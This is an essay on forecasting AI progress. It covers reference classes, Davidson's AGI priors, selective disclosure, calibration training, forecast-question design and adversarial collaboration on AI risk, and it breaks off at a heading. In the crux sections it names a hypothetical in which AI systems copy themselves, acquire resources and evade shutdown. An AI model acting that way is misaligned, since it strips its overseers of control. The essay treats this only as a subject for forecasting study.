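Flyvbjerg's categories put guided buses on wheels under roads and guided buses on tracks under rail. For an even chance of staying within budget, a £100 million guided bus scheme needs £115 million if it is classed as a road and £140 million if it is classed as rail. This is the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says it arises whenever someone can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that versions of it affect not just people who define probability as a frequency, as many philosophers think, but also people who use other interpretations, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief. If so, a forecaster can't escape the problem by calling the number a personal judgment.

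*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, shows how much the choice of reference class matters in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. The report deliberately ignored how capable AI had become and used only the effort that people had put into AI since 1956 and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

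The starting point was a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years, that gives 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of AI research and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious project. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with 1/p, where p is the first-trial probability, the chance that the very first year of effort would succeed:

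chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1/p + n)

To cover several trials, multiply together the chances that each one fails. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

chance of success within the next m trials = m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

Davidson used four reference classes to set p, the probability of developing AGI in the first year of trying. If p is 1/300, then after 64 years of failure, the probability of developing AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

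| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4.2% to 12% |
| Transformative technology that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Technology that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
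| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak. The conjectures had the best data but the least in common with AGI. Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

### Years, researchers or compute

Besides counting each calendar year as a trial, Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. Davidson assumed that the calendar-year results would be right for a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of papers, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

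The third definition was a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Davidson guessed from image recognition data that about five doublings of compute were equivalent to one doubling of research. The compute used for the largest run had doubled about 59 times since 1956. The future count depended on spending, so Davidson considered two cases, with the largest run costing either $100 million or $100 billion by 2036. The table converts every count to typical research years, with p set to 1/300.

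| Trial | Failures by 2020 | Trials from 2020 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 1% more research | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| 1% more compute, $100 million run | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| 1% more compute, $100 billion run | 193 | 69 | 12% to 13% |

The same history therefore supports anything from 4% to 13%, even with p held fixed. If the count starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and p is raised to 1/100, the compute version gives 28%. Davidson's overall estimate, a weighted mix of the versions, was 8% by 2036, and plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%.

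A reader who commented on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the model, called the model useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson's partial answer is that if the forecaster chooses p so that, say, the first 20 years have a 10% chance of success, splitting the years into months changes almost nothing. This resolves the problem of trial size, but it still matters whether the forecaster defines trials by years, research or compute.

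Davidson's model leaves out evidence on how close AI has come to AGI, so its near-term estimates are now probably too low. If nobody has met Davidson's definition of AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years, with 10 remaining before 2036, and the calendar-year estimate will fall from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. Six years of very fast progress will have made AGI look less likely, because the model counts them only as six more failures. Davidson acknowledged the omission, and warned in 2021 that it made the near-term estimates too high at the time.

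The compute assumptions also became outdated early. On the $100 million path, the largest run of 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is already close to that. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest run would reach the 2036 level of the $100 billion path in about 2030.

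### Trend extrapolation as an outside view

Base rates can make a forecaster expect too little change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier contests) in a 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four benchmarks. Assuming that little will change would explain such low probabilities, but the probabilities alone can't show how the forecasters reasoned. In the same tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

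That algorithm also used an outside view. Its reference class was past changes in the same measure, and it did not use predictions about what researchers might do next. Farmer and Lafond's backtests of technology costs are based on the same idea.

Lindy's Law, which Scott Alexander defends in Astral Codex Ten, is a special case of Davidson's formula. When 1/p is set to 1, the chance of no success in the next m trials after n failures is n/(n + m). Davidson applied the formula to the arrival of AGI and found that its absence would probably continue, while Alexander applied it to the end of the AI trend and found that rapid improvement would probably continue. These conclusions can't both hold for long unless AI can keep improving at this pace for decades without becoming able to do most cognitive work.

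The main question is which fact to treat as the status quo. A trend uses every score, while Davidson's model uses a single yes-or-no fact, so the trend deserves more weight where a good measure exists. But companies can distort a trend by choosing which scores to publish. Davidson's model is much less exposed to this because it relies on the number of years since 1956.

### Classes built from announced results

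Selective disclosure harms reference classes in a simple way, because successes get announced more often than failures. Suppose companies try a new training method 100 times and it works 30 times. They announce 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, which is 27 successes and 14 failures. An outsider who counts the announcements gets a success rate of 66% instead of 30%. In terms of odds,

announced odds = true odds × (share of successes announced / share of failures announced)

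A forecaster who sees a 66% success rate among announced results can estimate the true rate by trying several values for how much more likely companies are to announce a success than a failure. If they are twice as likely, the true rate is 49%. If they are ten times as likely, it is 16%.

Reference classes can leave out failures entirely. A forecaster for Kahneman's curriculum team who looked only at curricula on library shelves would have found that they took seven to ten years, but would have missed the 40% chance of never finishing. The team's expert knew about the abandoned projects only from memory. Flyvbjerg's road, rail and bridge classes also include only completed projects, so forecasters can't use them to estimate how often planners gave up. Davidson acknowledged the same bias in a list of 11 successful research efforts with a median completion time of 75 years, and tried to allow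 for it in the conservative estimate of 1/300.

### Past cases where hidden data came out

A better reference class would contain past cases in which a company withheld data, outsiders estimated it, and the data later came out. The errors in those estimates would show how wide a range to put around an estimate of the next undisclosed figure. AI has a few such cases, mostly about money and hardware.

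OpenAI disclosed in 2025 how much electrical power its computing used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the figures into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips and compares the result with an estimate based on reported cloud spending.

| Date | Estimate from spending | Estimate from disclosed power | Error of the spending estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 | 384,000 | 32% too high |
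| End of 2025 | 1.64 million | 1.74 million | 6% too low |

Both errors were well inside the spending estimate's 90% range, so its stated uncertainty was reasonable. But the errors went in opposite directions, which distorted the trend. The spending figures imply that OpenAI's computing power grew 3.2 times in 2025, and the power figures imply 4.5 times. Epoch AI published both estimates after the disclosure, so this comparison of methods is not a blind test.

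Anthropic provides two more cases because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private-company shares, gave a company projection of $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports from the filing that actual revenue was $11.6 billion. The projection was 6% too low, but it was Anthropic's own, so it tests the company's forecasting more than outsiders' forecasts.

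Press reports had also put Anthropic's spending on cloud computing at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Anthropic has since disclosed spending $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. If the press figure is right, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter. Steady growth of 30% a quarter would produce that amount and roughly matches the yearly growth in the press figures, so the leaked 2025 figure was probably close.

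Even with the hidden data, a forecast that extended Anthropic's 2.7-fold growth in spending from 2024 to 2025 by another year would have been too low. It would have given about $18.5 billion for the whole of 2026, but Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months. The average growth since 2023, about fourfold a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, would have given $27 billion. In this case, the choice of growth rate hurt the forecast more than the hidden data did.

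This class is too small to give a base rate, and it is also subject to selection bias, since companies publish their finances when they want to sell shares and seldom when business is bad. It also covers the wrong kind of data for most AI forecasts. Suppliers, investors and journalists can find evidence of spending, while only a few employees may know a score on an internal test. The clearest case involving capability is Claude Mythos Preview, whose published score made Anthropic's recent trend much steeper. Forecasters could enlarge the class with little effort by recording dated estimates of hidden scores now and checking them whenever a company publishes one. Until then, the errors of 6% to 32% for revenue and chips are probably a lower bound on the errors for hidden test results.

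## Calibration training and the wording of forecast questions

Forecasters can know about base rates and wide ranges without using them. Calibration training tries to make using them a habit, mainly by showing people how often they are wrong when they feel sure.

### How the training works

In the basic exercise, trainees answer practice questions, state how confident they are in each answer, and see the right answer soon afterward. After enough questions, they check whether about 80% of the answers they gave 80% confidence were right. In interval exercises, trainees estimate quantities by giving ranges that should contain the true figure 80% of the time, then count how many of the ranges did.

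A few ranges are weak evidence of how well calibrated someone is. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten 80% ranges will get six or fewer right about one time in eight. Thirty correct ranges out of fifty is much stronger evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated person would do that badly about one time in a thousand.

Learning to assign accurate probabilities takes even more practice. If a type of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 60% has an average Brier score only 0.01 worse than one who says 70%. The difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09 per question, so it takes over 300 questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. There are too few questions about AI, and they resolve too slowly, to provide that much practice. People who forecast AI therefore have to practise on other subjects, which helps only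 if the skill carries over.

Most courses add a checklist that prompts the forecaster to find a reference class and its base rate, average several estimates, use a simple statistical model where one exists, and watch for common biases.

### The Good Judgment Project's trials

The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. One of the competing university teams, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised experiments as part of its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

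In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to probability training, scenario training or no training, and varied whether they worked alone, saw the crowd's forecasts or worked in teams. Each training module took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught the checklist above, and scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training helped more, so the second year compared it with no training.

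The table gives average Brier scores for people who worked alone, grouped by when they made the forecast during the time a question was open. The project used Brier's original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2, so these numbers are twice what they would be on the scale in the first section. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.50.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
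|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Training cut first-week scores by about 9% in both years. The results for teams were less consistent. In the first year, probability training cut teams' first-week scores from 0.42 to 0.35. In the second year, trained teams scored 0.40 in the first week and untrained teams 0.38, though the trained teams did better in the middle weeks.

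*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison to all four years. Training that lasted less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%, which is a lot for so little time. The gains were larger in the first two years than in the last two. The project gave the training at the start of each forecasting year and kept revising it, so the trials show a gain that lasts about nine months and appears again each year, but not that one session helps for four years. The four-year analysis also counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so it applies to keen volunteers.

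In the final year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that they explained with comparison classes were more accurate. A module on political knowledge, added in the third year, was not associated with greater accuracy. Forecasters chose their own reasons, so this is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the view that comparison classes improve forecasts.

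### Overconfidence, narrow ranges and transfer

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, looked at overconfidence in 494,552 forecasts from the first three years of the tournament. Among people who worked alone, the untrained were 64.9% confident on average and right 60.7% of the time, while those given an hour of training were 63.5% confident and right 61.5% of the time. Training roughly halved the gap, mostly by lowering confidence. Experience made little difference, as forecasters with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as those with one.

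Forecasters were most overconfident when they said they were 100% sure. They were right 84% of the time in those cases, and 90% of the time when they said they were 95% sure. The most important lesson from this research is probably to avoid forecasts of 100%.

Still, reduced overconfidence probably explains only a small part of the gain. If everyone were overconfident by a uniform 4.3 points, that would worsen a score on the project's scale by only about 0.004, a tenth of the first-week gain from training. Uneven errors would worsen it more. But Mellers and colleagues found that training also made people better at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not, and this probably accounts for most of the improvement.

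These trials tested probabilities rather than ranges. The best evidence on ranges in AI forecasts is a survey that the website AI Digest ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In it, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025 and could add an 80% range to each answer. Epoch AI counted how many of those ranges contained the result.

| Question | 80% ranges that contained the result |
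|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 86.6% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 73.0% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 70.0% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | 57.7% |

On average, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the true value, which looks like good calibration, though the revenue ranges were clearly too narrow. But only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a usable range. The ranges for each question also tend to be right or wrong together, because they are all scored against the same result. Seven results are too few to tell whether people's 80% ranges contain the true value 80% of the time or only 60%.

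It is less clear whether training on one subject helps with another. Moore and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one of which gave people 45 minutes of training followed by 22 one-hour test sessions. Training reduced overconfidence in both, but the benefit faded and did not extend far beyond the kind of question practised. The tournament is more encouraging, since one general module helped on hundreds of questions about elections, wars and currencies.

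No trial in this literature has randomised training among people who forecast AI. Superforecasters, who had excelled at geopolitical questions, gave low probabilities to the benchmark scores that AI went on to reach, which is some reason to doubt that the benefits of training would transfer fully. Much may depend on which lessons people apply. Scenario training warned forecasters against overpredicting change, and that advice, though sensible for a government's next three months, is poor for AI benchmarks. Probability training taught them to extrapolate trends in continuous quantities, which would have helped.

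### What training can't supply

Training improves how people use evidence, but it can't give them evidence that nobody in the group has. In September 2011, the tournament's organisers asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered the figure as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on the question and untrained individuals averaged 1.31, about what they would have scored by forecasting 15% and 19% throughout. The trained teams had done what the course taught, and events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so this one result is no evidence against the training.

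AI forecasters often lack evidence that already exists. AI Digest told respondents that the record on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks from professional competitions, was 35%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%, but the organisers did not know. The median respondent forecast a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from the correct starting point would have given 72%.

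Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose every forecaster is off by 10 points because they start from the same outdated score, and each also has an independent error that is typically 15 points. One forecaster's typical error is √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points, while the average of 400 forecasts is still off by about 10. If training halved everyone's independent error, a single forecaster's typical error would fall to 12.5 points, but the average's error would stay at about 10. The forecasters would also agree more closely, which could make the shared error look like knowledge.

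### Two forecasts in one number

Better question wording can at least expose the gap. Many AI questions are about the highest *published* score by some date. The answer depends on what AI can do and also on whether anyone tests it and publishes the result:

P(published at or above x) = P(capable) × P(tested and published, given capable)

The formula assumes that published scores are accurate. Suppose two forecasters both give a 45% chance that someone will publish a score of at least 80% on a hacking test by the end of next year.

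| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some model can reach 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that someone tests it and publishes, if so | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of a published score of 80% or more | 45% | 45% |
| Chance that a capable model exists, if no such score appears | 9% | 82% |

A and B would appear to agree on a forecasting platform, but A is unsure whether AI will become capable enough, while B is nearly certain it will and expects companies to keep quiet. The last row follows from Bayes' rule. If the year ends without a published score, B's chance that a capable model exists is (0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.45), or 82%. A policymaker who read "45%" as the chance of a dangerous hacking ability would badly misunderstand B's view. Without a published score, the question would also settle as "no", and nobody would learn from that which forecaster was right about AI.

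The disclosure term also depends on how many companies could satisfy the question. If four companies have capable models and each has a 40% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. It is lower if their decisions are correlated, for example because they all worry about the same regulator. If the question is about one company's own report, the chance is only 40%.

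### Three questions from the 2025 survey

The median forecast for Cybench was 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and found two likely reasons for the miss. Some respondents relied on a sense that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Many others thought companies would avoid reporting a high hacking score because it would bring scrutiny. Companies do have reasons to withhold such scores, but the question needed only one of them to publish, and Anthropic did. Respondents who lowered their forecasts because they expected secrecy were wrong about disclosure, but in the results they appear to have been wrong about capability.

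The outdated starting score may account for up to half of the 20-point miss, so secrecy is only part of the explanation. Determining the result also took some judgment. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market that copied the survey question, specified the original 40 tasks. But Anthropic ran only 39 of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. If the missing task counts as a failure, the score is 80%.

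OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, rated models from low to critical on four risks, including persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. The survey's organisers asked whether OpenAI would report a model at "high" on persuasion by the end of 2025, and the median answer was a 40% chance. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. The organisers voided the question because there was no longer a rating to check.

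The same update changed how OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question about these risks as ambiguous too, but by the end of the year it had resolved as "yes". That may have been the sensible reading, but a forecaster couldn't have known in advance which reading would apply.

Voiding can distort a forecaster's track record. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 40% to each of ten such questions, and four are heading for "yes". If companies drop the category in two of those four cases and in none of the others, only two of the remaining eight questions, or 25%, settle as "yes". A well-calibrated forecaster then looks biased towards alarm. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion because a model was close to "high", but the settled questions alone can't show whether that happened.

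METR's RE-Bench sets seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a strong human expert's solution. The median forecast of 1.1 was close to the official result of 1.13, but that result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could well have scored higher, but nobody had tested them. A trader who commented on Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* had foreseen this problem. The trader was fairly sure that agents scoring above 0.8 existed but unsure that anyone would test them.

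If Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 0.6 on the two missing tasks, its score on all seven would have been 0.98. So the true record could have been above or below the forecast, which makes the close match weak evidence that the forecasters understood how fast AI was improving.

### Writing better questions

Forecast questions should name an independent measurer, because a question that depends on a company's own rating ends when the company changes its rating system. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which matches a question in AI Digest's next survey, relies on Epoch AI's published scores. The same measurer should also supply the starting figure. On FrontierMath, respondents saw OpenAI's figure of about 24% for o3, but Epoch AI's tests settled the question, and o3's best score on those tests was closer to 18.7%.

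An independent evaluator can't test a model it has no access to, and it may lack the staff or money to test every strong one. A forecast question should therefore say who will run the test, and preferably which models they have agreed to cover.

A forecast question should specify the test conditions, including how many attempts a model gets. The survey's organisers rejected a reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-Bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts. On Cybench they accepted up to ten attempts, since human teams in hacking competitions can usually submit more than once. Both decisions are defensible, but a forecaster who confused the two rules would have been answering a different question.

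**Forecasters can predict capability and disclosure separately.** Planned Obsolescence did this informally in the time horizon forecast from the first section. Its median was for the longest horizon METR would *report*, but its 80th percentile was a true horizon of probably about 40 hours, too long for METR to measure accurately.

A formal version would use two questions. The first could be whether any model released by 31 December 2027 can solve at least 36 of 40 specified hacking tasks, counting tests published by the end of June 2028. The second could be whether the developer of the best model published its score within 30 days of release. The extra six months give testers time to catch up, which RE-Bench lacked. They also let researchers find better ways of running the old model, so the first question should allow only tools that existed by 31 December 2027. Manifold's question on the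 Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar provision, but leaves the decision to the person who settles it.

Late testing doesn't help with models that companies never release. A forecast question about those models' capabilities will have a trustworthy answer only if someone with access to the companies' internal systems measures them.

The rule for settling a forecast question should state what happens if reporting stops. It could name a substitute source, such as a government tester. It could also count a dropped category as "no" on the disclosure question and "unknown" on the capability question, with both answers in the published record. Under Manifold's index question, if the method changes, the person settling it uses Epoch AI's latest scores, adjusts them if their meaning has changed, or declares the question ambiguous. That is better than the Cybench wording, which had no such clause,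 but it still leaves a lot to one person's judgment.

Whoever settles a forecast question should not gain from the answer. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of settling the 2025 survey and choosing its scoring method, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Anonymity removes the public credit for a good score, but a stronger rule would bar whoever settles the questions from forecasting on them.

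## Adversarial collaboration between forecasters who disagree

Better-worded questions do little to settle a disagreement if each side writes its own and later explains away the answers. Adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this by having both sides jointly design the test that should settle it.

The method comes from psychology. Miriam Erez had found that people perform better when they help set their own goals, while Gary Latham had found that assigned goals work just as well. They designed experiments together, with Edwin Locke as the neutral third party, and published jointly in 1988. They found that much of the conflict came from the instructions, because Erez's experimenters had assigned goals curtly and Latham's had explained the reasons for them.

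In 2001, Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published a protocol for adversarial collaboration. The two sides agree on a test, say which results would change their minds, and write down their predictions before seeing any data. An arbiter oversees the work, and everyone publishes together whatever the outcome. Mellers arbitrated between Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed about whether a well-known error in probability judgment disappears when questions ask about numbers of people instead of probabilities. After the experiments, Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently.

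Partial shifts in belief seem to be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way.

### The 2024 study of AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI experts and superforecasters had failed to converge on this question in the institute's 2022 tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up and later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*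 (2025).

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and expected them to put the chance above 10%. Over eight weeks, the sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view, and then they looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side.

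Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of them into precise questions, and participants spent ten minutes forecasting each one. Participants then spent about an hour on each of four more questions, some of them reworked from the best earlier ones. For each question, they gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The organisers could then calculate the chance of catastrophe if it did not, because the two conditional chances, weighted by how likely the event was to happen or not, must average to the person's original forecast of catastrophe.

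### How the study scored cruxes

A good crux has a real chance of going either way and a real effect on the forecaster's view. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in a measure called value of information. It uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The value of a crux is the improvement in log score that the forecaster should expect from learning its answer:

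value = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here C is the crux and U is the catastrophe. D is how much better someone who believes q expects to score by reporting q instead of p.

Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, this crux is worth 0.0045 to her. Learning whether the catastrophe happens would be worth 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% as much. That is about as good as the top questions resolving by 2030 were for the concerned group.

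Value of discrimination applies the same idea to a pair of people. It is positive if they should expect to disagree less once the crux resolves, and negative if more. The best crux on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The table shows the median pair, using the study's aliases.

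| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance of such a finding and Blake thought 15%, which the researchers pooled into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than now. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%. The gap would narrow if evaluators find nothing, because Yael would then worry less, but a positive finding would widen it.

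### What the best cruxes were

The next table gives group medians for five of the questions. Before the forecasters considered any of these questions, the median forecast of catastrophe was 25% among the concerned and 0.10% among the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Catastrophe if it happens (concerned) | Catastrophe if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
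| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1.0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

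Among the questions resolving by 2030, each side expected to learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. For the concerned group, this was the question about the alignment researchers' views, which scored 2.4% of the maximum for them and zero for the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think that if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would change yours too. They think this explains the result more than deference does. The median person in both groups expected to learn nothing from six questions, including whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether the US government would require testing before deployment.

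One of these questions has probably resolved already. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. Both groups had thought such a result unlikely, the concerned group more so than the sceptics. Their stated forecasts imply that it should barely change either group's view of the risk.

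Someone should ask the forecasters whether that is true, because what people say they will do with new evidence is an unreliable guide to what they will actually do. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously. On a question about AI causing two escalating disasters, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% in a separate, hour-long forecast.

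### Why views barely moved

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the public reaction to GPT-4, so the debate itself probably moved people even less than the medians suggest.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against one, that the groups had misunderstood each other, since each could list the other's best arguments much as the other would have. Different expectations about the next few years explained at most 5% to 10% of the disagreement for any one crux.

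Longer-term expectations mattered more to the disagreement. Both groups were around 90% sure that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in wellbeing, the concerned group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%.

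The researchers' remaining explanation is a difference in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived.

The small expected convergence partly follows from arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of closed-mindedness. A coherent forecaster's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, so a sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. No sceptic could honestly have named a crux that was likely to happen and would also sharply raise their forecast.

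### Two camps on the pace of AI

*AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts that its effects will spread gradually, as those of electricity did. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of that essay's claims, and Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find.

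In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who attended, drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The *AI 2027* side conceded that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people. They agreed that until then, automating part of AI research will speed up the research only modestly, because the remaining parts become the bottleneck. They also said that their 2027 scenario was faster than they expected. The three authors' median dates for strong AGI had moved from 2028, 2031 and 2031 in April to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

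Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal and would mean their view had failed. They accepted that AI might saturate nearly all the main current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, though they think this would be weak evidence about real jobs. They again acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

These are real concessions, but most are conditional, and neither side gave up its central forecast. The exercise also left out the binding parts of the protocol, with no arbiter, no agreed test and few probabilities. These omissions already make one forecast hard to score. Both camps said that in early 2029 AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently. An internal Claude model has since found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard some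 logic problems are. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), it did so with no human input. That looks like a miss for both camps, but either could reply that theoretical computer science isn't what they meant by science.

Narayanan has also named a crux on his own, according to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. The commenter reports him saying that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. This crux has a date, but no test for "fairly general-purpose" and no number for "significantly".

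### Cruxes about figures that companies withhold

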